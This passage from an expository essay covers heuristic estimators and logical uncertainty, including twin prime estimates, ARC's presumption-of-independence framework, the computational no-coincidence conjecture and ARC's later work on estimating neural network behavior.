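Once we have a distribution, calibration settles much of the choice between classes. It holds on every efficiently recognisable set that isn't too rare, so using a narrower such class can't noticeably improve the estimates. The guarantee stops applying well before the class shrinks to N alone, whose probability under program A is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰.

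An optimal estimator also stays optimal under a new distribution if the weights that convert the old distribution into the new one are bounded and efficiently computable. Going from program A to program B multiplies the probability of N by 3.24 if its factors leave remainder 1, and by 0.04 if they leave remainder 3. These weights are bounded, but anyone who could compute them would know the answer. The reply therefore fails in exactly the cases where the new distribution carries information about the answers that can't be efficiently computed from the questions.

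The bounds for fixed tests address a different part of the objection. The regularity lemma gives an explicit error bound for one finite set of questions, without taking a limit. But the error is still an average over those questions. With 1,000 equally likely questions and a permitted error of 0.01, an estimate could be completely wrong about ten of them and pass every test.

So none of the replies answers the objection for a single number. Someone who bets on many plates may not mind, because her winnings depend on the average. The objection matters more for a claim such as "there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2", which doesn't come from any obvious population of similar claims.

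### Estimates that start from arguments

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), written at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), defines a *heuristic estimator*. This is an efficient program that takes a formal statement, or a quantity to estimate, together with a set of arguments, and outputs its best guess in light of them. It always gives an answer and revises it when someone supplies another argument, whereas a program that checks proofs gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof.

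The main ingredient is the *presumption of independence*. If we have probabilities for A and B but know nothing about how they are related, we multiply them to estimate the probability of both. Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes x and x + 2. By the prime number theorem, we then expect about N/ln²N pairs up to N. For N = 1,000,000 this gives 5,239, and two more arguments improve it:

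| Argument | Estimated number of pairs below 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| x and x + 2 are each prime with probability 1/ln 1,000,000, independently | 5,239 |
| Smaller numbers are more often prime, so use 1/ln x for each x | 6,247 |
| Divisibility of x by 2, 3, 5 and so on affects x + 2 | 8,248 |

The true number of pairs is 8,169. The last argument raises the estimate by 32%, mainly because x + 2 is odd whenever x is, which doubles its chance of being prime. By the same reasoning, the conjecture that there are infinitely many pairs has probability 1, because the expected number of pairs grows without limit.

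Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways such an estimate can go wrong, and the probability of 1 covers only the first. The first is chance. They expect about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100 and would not be too surprised by none or several. (There are four.) The second is that somebody may notice a connection that the estimate ignores. For example, the first argument in the table would also predict about 5,239 pairs of primes x and x + 1, and infinitely many in all. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

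The same problem arises in a small logic circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of two gates outputs 1. The gates share an input and are strongly correlated, and the circuit outputs 1 with probability 25%. If we treat all the parts as independent, each gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8, so we estimate the circuit's probability as 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%.

### The wish list

Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator to have six properties:

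- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates, and likewise for multiples.
- If someone proves that a quantity is at least zero, a corresponding argument keeps its estimate at zero or above, whatever other arguments it receives.
- An irrelevant argument changes nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- It presumes independence until an argument gives a reason not to.

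They could state the properties about irrelevance and independence only informally, and they knew of no estimator with all six. Simple candidates are easy to rule out. One such estimator answers with the midpoint of the range that the proofs so far allow. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them, it estimates 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Its estimates add up to 2, although the four quantities always add up to 1. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) looks at a narrower version of the problem, in which the estimator only has to handle circuits.

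The list allows a valid argument to make the estimate worse. Let A, B and C each be 1 or −1, with an estimate of 0 for their sum. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof doubles the error. Someone who chooses which arguments to supply can usually mislead the estimator in this way. A heuristic estimator needs no distribution of questions, but its answer depends on which arguments it is given.

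Logical inductors learn from experience instead. According to Christiano and colleagues, the argument above would change an inductor's probability for the twin prime conjecture only after the inductor had observed that arguments of this kind predict well.

### Errors that the estimator itself cannot predict

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* adds the principle that an estimator can't predict its own errors. Iterated estimation makes this principle precise. The paper's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. Without any arguments, a reasonable estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, a proof that the second is 4 returns it to 90, and all twenty proofs together bring it to the true value, 78. At the start, the estimator should expect its later estimates to be 90 on average.

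A stronger condition, *error orthogonality*, requires that, by the estimator's own calculation, its error on one quantity be uncorrelated with its estimate of any other quantity from the same arguments or a subset of them. If there were a correlation, adding some multiple of the other estimate to the original one would reduce its expected error.

An estimator might meet these conditions by a trick. Whenever someone asks what it will think after further arguments, it could recognise the question and repeat its current estimate. The paper therefore turns to its objective conditions, such as *X-accuracy* over a distribution of expressions Y:

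E[(Y − f(Y))·X] = 0,

where f is the estimator and X is some other quantity that we can compute from the expression. This is close to F♯-optimality, with X as the adversary's stake:

| | Error orthogonality | X-accuracy | F♯-optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error according to | The estimator itself | A distribution | A distribution |
| Tests | Its own estimates from the same arguments or fewer | One given quantity X, or a given set of them | All efficient, bounded stakes |
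| Permitted error | None | None | Any in the fall space |

The trick doesn't work for the last two columns, because they involve the true answers. But X-accuracy is hard to achieve even for two quantities. Suppose we want to estimate a sum over all the ways of dividing n objects into pairs. Every possible pair has a random number, and each way of pairing the objects contributes the product of its pairs' numbers. For 20 objects, the sum has 654,729,075 terms. One argument gives the total for some conveniently structured set of terms, and a second gives the total for another set.

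The two totals are hard to combine. If each covers 100 terms and they have none in common, we should add them. If they cover the same 100 terms, we should give each a weight of 1/2, and if they share 50, a weight of 2/3. So we have to know the overlap to choose the weights, and the paper proves that computing it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula (Theorem 4.9). It also conjectures that no efficient way of combining the totals is accurate.

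In a second example, the paper estimates the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant without the minus signs. The accurate estimator it finds sometimes gives a negative estimate for a matrix whose entries are all positive, even though the permanent must then be positive. The paper concludes that the approach based on distributions is unlikely to succeed.

These results are weaker objections to F♯-optimality. The hardness theorem is about an error of exactly zero, while Kosoy and Appel allow small errors. They also consider only bounded quantities, whose averages we can estimate by sampling. In the pairing problem, by contrast, a few enormous products can dominate an average. For example, the square of a product of 20 standard normal numbers averages 1 but has a variance of about 3.5 billion. For a bounded version of the permanent, an adversary could bet against every negative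 estimate, so an F♯-optimal estimator could rarely be far below zero. However, F♯-optimality doesn't offer a way to take into account a new argument about one particular matrix.

### Coincidences and reasons

The estimator can only be as good as the arguments it receives, so the approach works only if surprising facts have arguments that explain them. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, there should be an explanation, though not necessarily a proof.

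Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this into a precise conjecture in 2025. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which take in 3n bits, put out 3n bits, and never give two inputs the same output. The coincidence, called P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 20, about 1.1 trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, about one in a million of these inputs, or roughly a million in all, would give an output that also ends in 20 zeros. The chance that none would do so is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. There are at most about 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ random circuits of the kind ARC suggests at this size, so chance alone should not produce even one with property P. But some circuits do have P, such as one that flips every bit, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

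The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time checking program V with two properties:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept the circuit.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice acts as the argument, and V checks only whether it makes P plausible. A circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern has property P with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. V can't reject all such circuits, because it has to accept those with P, so it may also accept many without P.

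If V had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP, meaning that every "no" answer to an NP problem has a short proof, as every "yes" answer does. Most complexity theorists and the conjecture's proposers think this is false. Because the conjecture requires only 99%, V just has to detect some structure that random circuits lack.

ARC discarded earlier versions. In one, the coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input, but V could check this well enough by trying a few random inputs. Another version, described in the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, concerned networks with far too many triangles and turned out to be true for an uninteresting reason.

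### Evidence for and against

ARC's evidence is mostly the intuition behind Gowers's principle. In the same comments, ARC reports that small random circuits with property P had an obvious structure that explained the property, but that larger circuits may not. A critic argued that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. The reply was that the principle covers only facts too unlikely to occur by chance anywhere in a large collection, which excludes the fact that an ordinary program happens to stop after 100 steps.

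In March 2025, the forum post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proved, under an extra assumption about how one problem reduces to another, that the 99% could be any percentage below 100, not counting the circuits that have P. Each round of the construction removes at least a fixed share of the circuits that V wrongly accepts. If that share is 10%, cutting wrong acceptances from 1% to 0.01% takes 44 rounds. But each round may also raise V's running time to a fixed power. If each round squares the running time, 44 rounds multiply its exponent by about 18 trillion.

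The post's author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false, but notes that a disproof would show that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. The Alignment Research Center expects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of set theory can't prove it, because they can't rule out a circuit that has property P by chance. No proof or counterexample appears to have come out by late 2026.

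The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved to a more concrete goal. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes analyzing the structure of neural networks to estimate their behavior at least as well as random sampling does. ARC hopes eventually to estimate how often a network would do something catastrophic without first seeing it happen.

Michael Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, June 2026) uses the numbers up to 2³⁰ to illustrate the difference from sampling. Each number gets +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If 1,000 of these values add up to 20, a sampler would estimate the overall average as 20/1,000, or 0.02. An estimator that presumes the other values are unrelated and equally likely to be +1 or −1 would answer 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. Winer's rule is never to assume that unseen cases resemble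 the ones already seen. Kosoy and Appel's estimator for problems with a sampler makes this assumption when it picks the program with the best record on its own examples.

Winer reports an algorithm that beats sampling for simple neural networks with random weights. Its accuracy is an average over those weights, so it isn't guaranteed for any particular trained network. The estimator would need advice about the network's structure to provide that guarantee, and Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. Nobody has announced an estimator with the six properties that Christiano and colleagues listed in 2022.
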